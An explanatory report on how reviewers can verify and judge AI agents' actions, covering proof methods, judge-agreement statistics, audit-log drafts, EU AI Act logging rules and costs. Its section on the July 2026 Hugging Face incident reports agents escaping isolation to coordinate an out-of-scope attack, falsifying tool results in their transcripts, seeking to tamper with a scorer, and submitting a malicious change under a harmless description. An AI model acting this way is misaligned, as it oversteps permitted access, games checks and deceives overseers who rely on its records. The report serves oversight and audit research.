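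The result itself still reveals some information, because anyone who learns that the payment was within the limit can work out that the earlier payments totaled $200 or less.

An operator could also cheat by setting e to zero. To prevent this, the proof must tie e to a commitment, a short value that fixes the hidden figure, and the commitment must come from someone the reviewer trusts, such as the bank. Similarly, a provider could commit to its secret weights and prove that they produced an output, but the reviewer wouldn't know which model those weights belonged to unless a trusted party had inspected them.

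For language models, these proofs are far too slow for everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that needs about 44 minutes for each token from a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, proving a 50-token payment request would take about 37 hours. Another system, for a model with 13 billion weights, needs 986 seconds to prepare commitments and 803 seconds to prove each pass through the model. Extrapolating to 2,000 tokens gives about 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proofs. The two systems date from 2024 and 2025.

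A small policy program should take much less computation to prove than a model. The payment rule needs two additions and a few comparisons, while a model with 7 billion weights performs billions of multiplications for every token. Most of the proving work would probably go into checking the hashes and signatures on the inputs. Published measurements for such policy programs are hard to find, so the amount of computation needed is uncertain.

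### Comparing the three routes

| Route | What it can prove | What the reviewer must assume | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model again | The claimed model gives this output for this prompt and seed, exactly or within rounding | The recorded prompt is true, and nobody chose the seed afterwards | 4–17% more time per token with Detent, no extra cost to the provider with Token-DiFR, plus the reviewer's own computing |
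| Hardware attestation | The measured software was loaded and signed this record | The chip maker is honest, nobody tampered with the machine, and the software and its inputs are sound | About 34% slower responses in Sahara AI's test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The stated program gives this result on the committed data | The cryptography is secure, the equations match the program, and the committed data is true | 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights, uncertain for a small policy |

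If the reviewer can see the policy and all the inputs, recomputing the decision takes fewer resources than any of these methods. If the inputs are confidential, a zero-knowledge proof may be practical for a simple rule, and attestation can handle more complicated programs. The most direct check on an open model is to run it again. Checking a proprietary model usually requires the provider's cooperation.

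An operator could compute a valid zero-knowledge proof after a payment had gone out, so the proof alone doesn't show that an approved program checked the action *before* it happened. Salfeld-Nebgen avoids this by making the proof a condition of the action. When a decision depends on a calculation, such as the dose of a drug, the agent runs approved code and submits either an attestation or a zero-knowledge proto the hub. The hub checks the submission against a registered hash of the code before authorizing the action.

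## Verdicts that need human or model judgement

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a program applied a rule, but only if someone can write the rule as a program. Many rules about agents' conduct can't be written that way. For example, a firm may require an agent to keep identifying information out of an email, follow the spirit of its task, or avoid acting deceptively.

### Where recomputation stops

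Suppose a hospital's agent emails a journalist about "the patient in the burns unit who won last year's regional chess title". A program that searches for names, birth dates and addresses finds none, but the journalist could probably identify the patient with a quick search. Whether a message identifies someone depends on what its readers know or can look up, which logs don't record.

The spirit of a task depends on purposes the user never wrote down. If a user asks an agent to "clear out" an inbox and it deletes 4,000 messages, a complete record of the deletions doesn't show whether the user wanted the messages archived instead. Deception depends on what the agent led someone to believe and, on some definitions, also on what it intended.

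An operator can reduce how much of a verdict needs judgement. A hospital, for example, could forbid its agent to email journalists, and a program could check the agent's emails against a list of journalists' addresses. A reviewer can also establish mechanically that an agent described a file change as "formatting" when it altered the payment code, but someone still has to decide whether the description was deceptive or careless.

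The definition of sufficient evidence depends on every complete history having one correct verdict, which may not hold for rules that need judgement. If it doesn't, reproduction has to be defined more weakly, as another qualified judge reaching the same verdict at a stated rate when given the same material and the same rubric (the written instructions for judging). The second judge therefore needs more than the content being judged, including the rubric.

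| Evidence | Why a second judge needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact content judged, with its context | A summary already contains someone else's judgement |
| The rubric, in the version used | The two judges might otherwise answer different questions |
| Worked precedents, with reasons | They show how to apply the rubric to borderline cases |
| Identity and version of each judge | A person may have an interest in the result, and a model's verdict may change with its version or prompt |
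| Each judge's verdict before any discussion | Discussion can turn three opinions into one |
| Disagreements, and how the judges resolved them | They show how close the case was |

In the hospital example, the rubric question might be whether "a reader using public sources" could identify the patient. Without that phrase, one judge might imagine a stranger and another a colleague from the ward. Judges also need the option of answering "undecidable", because a forced yes or no can hide that the material was insufficient to decide.

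### How often judges agree

Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five judges, the figure is 94.2%.

The rate at which a second judge reproduces a verdict is a different number. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong:

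0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A reviewer who repeated a single judge's work would reach a different verdict in about a third of cases, even though both were fairly competent.

Real judges also share errors. Suppose each judge is still right 80% of the time overall, but they all make the same error on one case in ten, perhaps because the rubric has a gap. On the other nine, they err independently.

| Judges on each panel | Right, independent errors | Second panel agrees, independent errors | Right, some shared errors | Second panel agrees, some shared errors |
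|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 80% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.4% | 86.9% | 94.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 97.9% |

Shared errors make the panels less accurate but more likely to agree. In this example, no panel can be right more than 90% of the time, however many judges it has. Frequent agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when judges are likely to make the same mistakes, as several copies of one model might.

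Agreement can also be high because most cases are easy. If 90% of emails comply, two judges who never read them and answer "complied" at random nine times in ten will agree 82% of the time. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how far agreement exceeds that level:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 90% of these emails, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is less than half of the possible improvement over chance. A small sample also makes the agreement rate uncertain. If the judges agree on 18 out of 20 cases, the rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%.

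### What the Hugging Face investigators received

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what judging an agent's conduct involves. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages and then attacked Hugging Face together. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents did and why. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

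*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the researchers' material in detail. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI employees. They couldn't retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the main model involved, an internal research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

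OpenAI set the period under investigation and agreed seven questions with the researchers. It could redact any non-public information from their report beyond the scope and terms of the engagement. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the researchers noticed no sign of redaction. The engagement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI invited the team back twice, for six days in total. By the second visit, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the team sampled messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. For 15 messages about the attack, the team found only three writers. OpenAI found six for the same 15, then traced 25% of a larger sample of about 300.

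OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. This time the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them, and another six to a likely agent. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the board's relevant activity. This claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, since 99 out of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval that starts just below 95%.

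The extra transcripts changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The researchers did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified tool call results in their own transcripts. A judge with only the earlier transcripts could have followed the same rubric and reached a different verdict on whether the agents had concealed anything.

### Which findings are counts

| Finding | What it rests on |
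|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the message board | Text search of the transcripts |
| They sent more than 70,000 messages and files | Count of entries, after software had reassembled the files |
| About 700 agents took part in the attack | Labels that a model assigned to passages in the transcripts |
| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool results | A model's labels and follow-up analysis |
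| 97 of 100 agents joined the attack at least partly to learn about the test's scorer | A model's reading of the agents' reasoning, which the researchers did not check in detail |
| Agents knew that the attack was out of scope | Quotations, and a model's labels on 10 to 30 transcripts |
| Agents rarely tried to hide from people | A model's failure to find many clear examples |

The figure of 700 is less solid than the figure of 1,200 because it is a total of individual judgements about what counts as taking part. A different definition could change the total even if the evidence stayed the same. To reproduce the figure, a reviewer would need the transcripts, the instructions given to the model, and the model's label for each passage.

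The report includes many of the text patterns the team used to sort messages, which is more than most investigations disclose, but an outsider can't rerun them without the full set of messages. OpenAI also limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, so some of the published excerpts are paraphrases. A second judge who reads a paraphrase relies partly on the first judge's interpretation.

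Nobody has published a second, independent verdict on the interpretive findings. The three researchers worked as one team, and OpenAI's report drew partly on theirs. Both sides describe repeating only one piece of analysis, the tracing of messages, which concerned a question with a countable answer.

Wijk and colleagues also disclose pressures on their own judgement. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They acknowledge that this affected decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers can take these pressures into account only because the team disclosed them, so a packet should identify the judges and their interests.

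### Models as judges

The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, too long for three people to read, so the team delegated most of the analysis to agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' mistakes are useful evidence about model judges, though they come from a hurried investigation rather than a controlled test.

The share of agents flagged depended heavily on the criteria. In one scan, at least 20% of agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier scans used looser criteria that included some other forms of interference with the scorer, and flagged about 50%.

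The model also missed cases and raised false alarms. An early scan for deception didn't pick up the falsified tool results. A later scan designed to find them missed at least one case the researchers knew about. When they looked for agents that had considered alerting a human, the model returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real.

Two readings of the same conduct can differ widely. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description. Wijk and colleagues consider this plainly deceptive, but the first analysis agent to write up the episode didn't make the deception clear. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change and, as far as the submitting agent knew, the owner might have approved it too. A reviewer whose packet contained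 only one of these write-ups would not have known about the disagreement.

The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. This could be self-preference, a tendency of model judges to favour output from their own model or similar ones. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and all or nearly all of the rest ran on another OpenAI model. But the judge might have been just as lenient towards any agent after reading millions of words of its reasoning. Separating the two explanations would require giving judges from several companies the same transcripts, including some from each company's agents. A judge with a self-preference would be more lenient than the others towards its own company's agents but not towards other companies' agents.

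Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they noticed no instance of it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that the analysis agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Dai and colleagues found similar overconfidence in their model readers, which overrated how much of their evidence came from an independent source.

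People can check a model judge by reading some of the transcripts it flagged and a random sample of those it didn't. This is a better check than running the same judge ten times, which would measure its consistency but could miss a mistake it makes every time. The random sample is needed because reading only flagged transcripts can't reveal violations the model missed. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,300 transcripts, and people find violations in three of 60 chosen at random from the other 1,200. That is 5%, so the model has probably missed about 60 transcripts with violations, but the sample is so small that the true number could be much lower or higher.

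The researchers still think the model was worth using, because they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the same time without it. They also believe a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

### The agent's own explanation

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working on a task, before it acts. An explanation comes afterwards, usually because someone asked for one. Either is faithful if it reflects what led to the action. Most verdicts don't depend on faithfulness, but a verdict on deception may if the rule refers to the agent's intent.

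The Hugging Face case gives good reasons to keep the chain of thought. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," which makes it hard to argue that it had misunderstood its instructions. The reasoning also helped the researchers interpret the falsified tool results. After one test, an agent wrote that the real output had not come back. The transcript shows the command and an output that doesn't match it, so a reviewer can confirm the falsification without relying on the agent's word.

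The same transcripts show why a verdict shouldn't rest on the reasoning alone:

- **The agent may be wrong.** The agent that started the main message board wrote that many others had discovered messaging simultaneously, apparently without realizing that it had inspired them. Many agents also believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, but OpenAI wasn't using one that did.
- **A plan isn't an action.** One agent's reasoning ended with a decision to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chances of passing. The researchers' analysis didn't establish whether it went ahead.
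- **Silence isn't innocence.** The scans found very little reasoning about hiding from people, but the researchers warn that they may have missed clearer cases. An agent can also write a misleading description without first writing that it intends to mislead.

A model might also adjust its reasoning for whoever reads it. The researchers found no agent planning to manipulate its chain of thought to fool the scorer. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't look at their reasoning, so they had little reason to disguise it. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a research note on how well models could manipulate their chain of thought if they tried. In October, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, according to the summary in METR's *Updates*, and urged developers to protect their monitoring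 tools as critical security infrastructure.

An incident like this can't show how often chains of thought are faithful, because nobody independently knows the true cause of each action. Researchers can estimate the rate by planting a cause. Suppose they add a hint to a question, and in 100 runs the model changes its answer to match. If only 40 of the chains of thought mention the hint, the other 60 omit something that affected the answer. This rate applies only to that model and that kind of task, and it can't show whether the reasoning in one disputed case is faithful.

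A reviewer should therefore use the chain of thought to decide where to look, and base the verdict on other records where they exist. The wording of a rule can make this easier. If "acted deceptively" means "gave a misleading description to someone likely to rely on it", a judge needs to see the description, what it described and who received it. The judge can then call the harmless-sounding description of the malicious change deceptive without deciding what the agent intended.

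### What access a second judge would need

In July, before the investigation began, METR published the questions that an outside inquiry into such an incident should answer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they include whether an agent would have done something worse under other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. Both questions were outside the scope of the six-day investigation. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI's restrictive terms and called for the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations.

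In October 2026, METR set out a fuller proposal for assessing the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote that outside researchers would ideally have about as much access to the developer's code and infrastructure, including its training code and simulation tools, as an employee working on similar questions. They could then choose their own transcripts instead of asking the developer for a better selection, and run experiments to test their interpretations.

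Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind the same month. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture with the researchers. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

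OpenAI reached agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's investigation would be "less expansive" in scope than the October proposal. Another assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. One claim it will assess is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its developers' intentions.

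Under terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish a finding from conversations with OpenAI employees only if it establishes the finding independently or obtains a formal attestation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

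An assessor with an employee's access can reach a better-informed verdict, but a reader who sees only the published report can't reproduce it. A second team could reproduce it if they had the same access and rubric and recorded their verdicts before reading the first team's.

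## What current formats and laws require

Few reviewers will get the same access to a developer's systems as its employees have. Most receive records that the operator's software wrote and the operator kept. Several groups have published formats for such records, and EU law will require some companies to keep them.

### Individual drafts and working-group drafts

Three individual Internet-Drafts from August 2026 each specify a record format:

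- Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, specifies a signed record of a decision to allow or deny a tool call.
- Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, specifies a signed record of an action and its outcome.
- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, specifies a log for a whole session.

A fourth draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, belongs to WIMSE, an IETF working group on how programs prove their identity to each other. It began as an individual draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The working group adopted that draft and replaced it with its own version, which Zhao calls AIMS.

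Adoption means that a group of IETF participants has agreed to work on a draft, not that the draft is a standard. An individual draft lacks even that agreement. Sharif's draft lists "Standards Track" as its intended status, which is the author's aim, not an IETF decision. An Internet-Draft is valid for at most six months, and its authors can change it at any time. The word "must" in a draft applies only to software that claims to follow the draft, and as Zhao notes, it creates no legal duty.

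### Four formats compared

| Evidence | Farley, version 03 | Sahu, version 00 | Sharif, version 01 | AIMS, version 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arguments | Optional hash; spending receipts must state the amount | Details of the action required, preferably as hashes | Details of the action required; hash of the input optional | Not among the minimum fields |
| Policy version | Optional hash of the policy | No separate field | No field common to all records | Not among the minimum fields |
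| Policy inputs | Optional references, without the data itself | No separate field | Trust level; optional result of a sanctions check | Risk state that influenced the decision |
| Bound approval | Possible through an optional signed reference | No separate field | No common field for a grant | A confirmation needs a grant from the authorization server |
| Second writer | Other parties can sign pieces of evidence | Not required | Optional, but the record must name it | Authorization server issues the grants |
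| Coverage | Optional hash chain | Hash chain | Hash chain; high-risk systems must also record certain actions beforehand | Log must cover authorization decisions |
| Replay instructions | For the signature and chain | Six steps for checking the log | For the chain | Left to each deployment |

None of the four requires a record of the day's earlier payments, so a log could comply with any of them and still leave a reviewer unable to reach a verdict on the $4,800 payment.

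Farley comes closest to covering that payment. A spending receipt must state the amount and currency, and it can place the agent's use of its budget in one of four bands, from "low" to "exceeded". Suppose the band covers all of the day's payments, including the $4,800. It would be "high" if that was the first payment (96% of the $5,000 limit) and "exceeded" if the agent had already paid $600 (108%). A reviewer could then tell the two histories apart, but only by trusting the signer. Farley deliberately leaves the limit and exact remaining budget out of the receipt, so the reviewer can't recompute the band.

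Sahu's format has one field, "params", for all details of an action. An operator could put the arguments, the policy version and the earlier payments there, but Sahu advises recording hashes and identifiers instead of content, because receipts last for years and are shared outside the company. Sahu's abstract says a receipt covers the policy decision, but the format has no separate field for it. Another field records whether the action succeeded. If its value is "false" and "params" doesn't include the reason, a reviewer can't tell whether a policy blocked the action or the action ran and failed.

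If an operator adds its own policy field outside "params", the signature doesn't cover that field. The hash in the next record does, but someone could still change the field in the last record, which has no next record, without breaking the signature or the chain.

### Approvals, timing and independent evidence

AIMS has the strictest rule on approvals. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the agent turn a user's confirmation into a request to the authorization server, which could then ask the user through a phone app. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for this doesn't work well for confirmations midway through a task, and that further specification may be necessary. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the grant names the recipient or the attachment, which P-7 requires in Zhao's email case.

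Sharif's main contribution is requiring each record to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. In a high-risk system, the software must record the authorization decision before any action that changes something outside the system, such as sending a message. This record doesn't prove that the decision came first, although Sharif argues that it does. The program that writes the record also fills in the timing field, so it could write the record afterwards and label it "pre_execution". That would break Sharif's rules, but a reader might not be able to tell. An outside timestamp helps, but the reviewer also needs to know from the receiving service when the action happened.

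A reader can misinterpret the outcome field too. "Success" means the action completed as intended if the record was written after the action, but only that the agent had permission to proceed if it was written before. A reviewer who counted every "success" as a completed payment would count some payments that never went out.

Farley gives the most careful rules for evidence from a second writer. A receipt can include statements from other parties, such as an administrator's statement that the agent had the right to use certain data. Farley lets a reviewer treat such a statement as independent only under four conditions:

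1. The statement carries its source's own signature.
2. The reviewer obtained the source's public key from somewhere other than the receipt.
3. The reviewer has grounds to believe that the receipt's signer doesn't control the source.
4. The signature is valid.

Without the third condition, a company could create a second key, sign its own statement and present it as outside evidence. A bank's signed list of earlier payments could meet all four conditions, but a list signed by the company's accounts department would fail the third if the reviewer distrusted the whole company.

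Farley also offers a shared identifier so that two programs checking the same action can issue matching receipts. The identifier is a hash of the agent, the type of action, the permissions required and the time. It leaves out the action's arguments, such as an email's recipient, so matching identifiers don't show that both programs checked an email to the same person.

Sahu states that the format can't support the claim "this log shows everything the agent did". The format doesn't require an outside party to hold the latest hash, because some of the machines it targets have no network connection. Sahu does cite another draft in which an independent custodian keeps the log.

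### Checking records in several formats

A reviewer with evidence from several products may need a different checking program for each. Farley signs the record in the same canonical form that Msebenzi's evidence.* draft uses, while Sahu puts the main fields in its own order. An older variant of Farley's format signs different bytes, so the reviewer has to identify the variant before checking anything.

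Sahu avoids this difficulty for the hash chain but not for the signature. Each record contains a hash of the previous line exactly as it appears in the file, so the reviewer can check the chain without converting anything to canonical form.

According to Sahu, four independent programs can verify these receipts, and commercial software for macOS produces them. The count seems too high, because one of the four is a set of modes in a command-line tool that runs another. The programs check only whether a receipt is intact, not whether a payment was within its limit.

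### The gap in the seven audit fields

Kasselman and colleagues list seven items that every audit event must record. For two emails from the agent in Zhao's case, one to the firm's lawyer and one to a newspaper, the entries might look like this:

| Required item | Email to the lawyer | Email to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | doc-agent | doc-agent |
| User or system it acted for | Alvarez | Alvarez |
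| Resource or tool | Mail | Mail |
| Action requested and decision | Send email, allowed | Send email, allowed |
| Time and correlation identifier | 10:02, request 71 | 15:40, request 94 |
| Risk state that influenced the decision | Normal | Normal |
| Withdrawn permissions or other remedies, with their cause | None | None |

Neither entry includes the recipient or the attachment, so a reviewer can't tell which email broke P-7. The correlation identifier may lead to a mail gateway's record that contains both, but only if the gateway kept one.

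The list of seven items is a minimum. The same part of the draft requires enough monitoring to "reconstruct agent behavior and authorization context after execution". One operator could reasonably conclude that this includes the recipient of an email, while another could treat the seven items as sufficient and leave the recipient out.

Zhao found the same gap in version 00 of AIMS, so the gap remained after the working group adopted AIMS. By contrast, according to Zhao, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026*, a guide from a software security nonprofit, calls for operators to log arguments such as the recipient.

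In early September 2026, people on the working group's mailing list discussed "Binding OAuth-authorized calls to specific tool-call arguments", according to the subject lines in the IETF archive. AIMS uses OAuth for grants. Tying a grant to a recipient would let a server refuse to send an email to anyone else, but a reviewer would still need a log that recorded the recipient.

AIMS requires policies to have version numbers, but the seven items don't include the version that applied, so recording it is left to the operator. The operator also chooses the criteria for compliance and decides how long to keep the records.

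### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets a minimum period for keeping logs, but only for high-risk systems. These include the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in certain products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that emails a firm's documents or pays its suppliers will usually fall outside both groups.

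The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds its own agent can be both. The text adopted in 2024 divides the duties as follows:

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
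| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |

Article 12 requires that a system be able to record events throughout its lifetime, but it doesn't set how long the logs must be kept. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum for keeping them. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

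Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor how the system operates. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 doesn't mention the arguments of a tool call, the version of an internal policy or a person's approval.

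Article 21 lets a competent authority request access to logs that a provider controls, but it doesn't give a private reviewer the same right.

After the 2026 amendment, the duties for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028, according to Zhao. Sharif's draft still gives the old date of 2 August 2026.

### The logging standards

Standards may eventually make Article 12 more specific. If a provider follows a harmonised European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, for this purpose. Sharif still cited it with the draft prefix "prEN" in August 2026.

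ISO/IEC 24970 is an international project on logging by AI systems. ISO circulated a draft in 2025, so if an operator's documents cite the standard, a reviewer should check which edition the operator followed. According to Sahu, the standard specifies what information a log should hold but not a common record format that protects against tampering. An ISO standard also doesn't create the legal presumption by itself. Sharif claims that the *Agent Audit Trail* format maps to both documents, but this is the author's own assessment.

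### Two readings of Article 12

On the narrower reading, a provider satisfies Article 12 if its system automatically records the right events. The wording supports this reading, because Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) don't mention signatures, hash chains, a second writer or the ability to recompute a decision.

*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* argues that the EU AI Act effectively requires a record that a stranger can recompute, even where its wording describes only a log. The post appears on a European Commission community site and was written by the developer of Vaara, an open tool for verifying records. It gives the example of a dispute 18 months after an agent acted, and argues that even a complete and unaltered log wouldn't settle it, because the log is the operator's own account of its conduct.

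The argument about evidence is sound, and the falsified aider records illustrate it. The legal conclusion is much weaker, because a law can require records that wouldn't settle every dispute. Article 12 gives the log's purposes as noticing risks and monitoring the system, and an honest company can use an ordinary log for both. The article doesn't explicitly require a log that would convince someone who distrusts its author. The best argument for reading that requirement into it is that an authority can't rely on an ordinary log to monitor a dishonest company.

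Several claims about the Act go further than its text:

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically | Article 12 |
| Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months | Articles 19 and 26(6) |
| Logging must conform to recognized standards or common specifications | Sharif, who attributes it to Article 12(2). The Commission's 2021 proposal contained this rule, but the adopted article doesn't |
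| A format that only its author can check can't satisfy the Act | Sahu's inference |
| A stranger must be able to recompute the record | The Vaara developer's inference |

Vaara's developer wants the Act to require, among other things, proof that nobody secretly omitted an action. Even Vaara's design wouldn't fully provide that proof, because the sequence numbers and final marker in its receipts can't reveal an action that nobody logged.

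In the 18-month dispute, if the six-month minimum suited the system's purpose, the company could have deleted the log a year before anyone asked for it. A customer who wants records that last longer, or that an outsider can check, would be safer requiring them in the contract than relying on the broader reading.

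## How much evidence costs, and how to choose the amount

A customer who asks in a contract for longer retention or outside checks will probably have to pay for them. Evidence about an agent's actions has five separate costs:

- delay, if the agent waits while software checks or records an action
- storage
- the reviewer's time
- engineering work
- exposure of private data to more people, for longer

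Reducing one burden can increase another. For example, an operator that stores only hashes saves space and exposes less information, but the reviewer may have to spend time asking for the originals.

### Delay before the action

Aegis is a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and produces signed, hash-chained records. Nian and colleagues report that it added a median of 8.3 ms per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, and no more than 23.1 ms for 99% of them. These times include extracting the call's contents, a network request, a scan for risks and the policy check. A model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so few users would notice the delay.

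Hashing and signing alone take even less time. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that work across organizations, all the checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that recording an event took 22.42 microseconds in a hash chain and 0.24 microseconds in an ordinary list. The hash chain took about 93 times as long, but added only about 22 microseconds per event.

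Checks that involve judgement are slower than cryptographic ones. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 0.2 ms for signatures and hashes and 150–500 ms for a check by a language model. A person usually takes much longer. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for enforcing signed permissions, includes a plan to measure how long people take to confirm an action and how often they abandon the request, but gives no results.

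Aegis can also hold a call until a person approves it, and the reported times don't include that wait. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, an agent making 10,000 harmless calls a day would have about 120 flagged, and a person might have to look at each one.

### Why the measurements don't compare directly

| System | Reported cost | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 8.3 ms median, 23.1 ms at the 99th percentile | 1,000 intercepted calls, including a network request and a content scan |
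| ClaimReceipt | 0.021% of the model's running time, 9.9 KB per transaction | 30 simulated hotel transactions, about 2 seconds of model time each |
| The *Hearsay* ledger | 1.08 times the size of the records it checks, 2.78 times as stored | Coding runs of at most seven minutes, with GPT-5.5 as the model |
| Agent Flight Recorder | 48 microseconds median, 512 bytes per event | Synthetic agent workloads |

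These figures include times, sizes and, for the ledger, ratios that depend on how much the harness writes. The systems also do different jobs. Aegis decides whether to allow a call, while the *Hearsay* ledger keeps a second account of a whole run. Dai and colleagues explain that their ledger is 2.78 times the size of the records because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger keeps each version.

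Overhead percentages are especially misleading because they depend on how long the underlying task takes. Zhu and Chang added 0.428 ms to about 2,000 ms of model time, an overhead of 0.021%. With a model that finished in 200 ms, the same work would have been 0.21%. The prototype in *Proof of Execution* (2026) adds a roughly constant 2.7 ms, which was 65.9% of overhead on a minimal task but 4.4% on a batch of concurrent work.

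All three of the main measurements come from researchers testing their own systems. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this about Aegis and say that independent replication would strengthen their case. The results show that low overheads are possible in these settings, but not how large the overhead would be for a company with thousands of busy agents.

### Storage and reading time

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives a sense of scale. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions over five days. If each action had a 9.9 KB packet like ClaimReceipt's, the total would be:

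17,600 × 9.9 KB ≈ 174 MB

That would fit easily on a phone. But a person who read one action a minute, without stopping, would need:

17,600 minutes ÷ 60 ÷ 24 ≈ 12.2 days

Help Net Security makes the same calculation of reading time. With eight-hour days, the reader would need about 37 working days.

Both inputs are rough. The 9.9 KB figure comes from short hotel transactions, and an action that returned a large file could need far more space. Understanding an action can take anywhere from seconds to an hour. The estimate shows only that reading time can outweigh storage at these sizes.

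Storage can still become expensive at a larger scale. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a million runs a day, each with a thousand events of 512 bytes. These would produce about half a terabyte of audit records a day, or roughly 94 terabytes over six months, not counting the content the records refer to. Evidence about the model's calculations takes more space per action. *IMMACULATE* estimates up to about 1 KB per token, so a session in which a model wrote a million tokens could need about 1 GB.

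Operators can save reviewers a lot of reading time by writing rules precise enough for a program to check. ClaimReceipt's check with the private data opened took a median of 734 microseconds, so 17,600 similar checks would take about 13 seconds. A person would then need to read only the cases where the replay failed or gave a different verdict.

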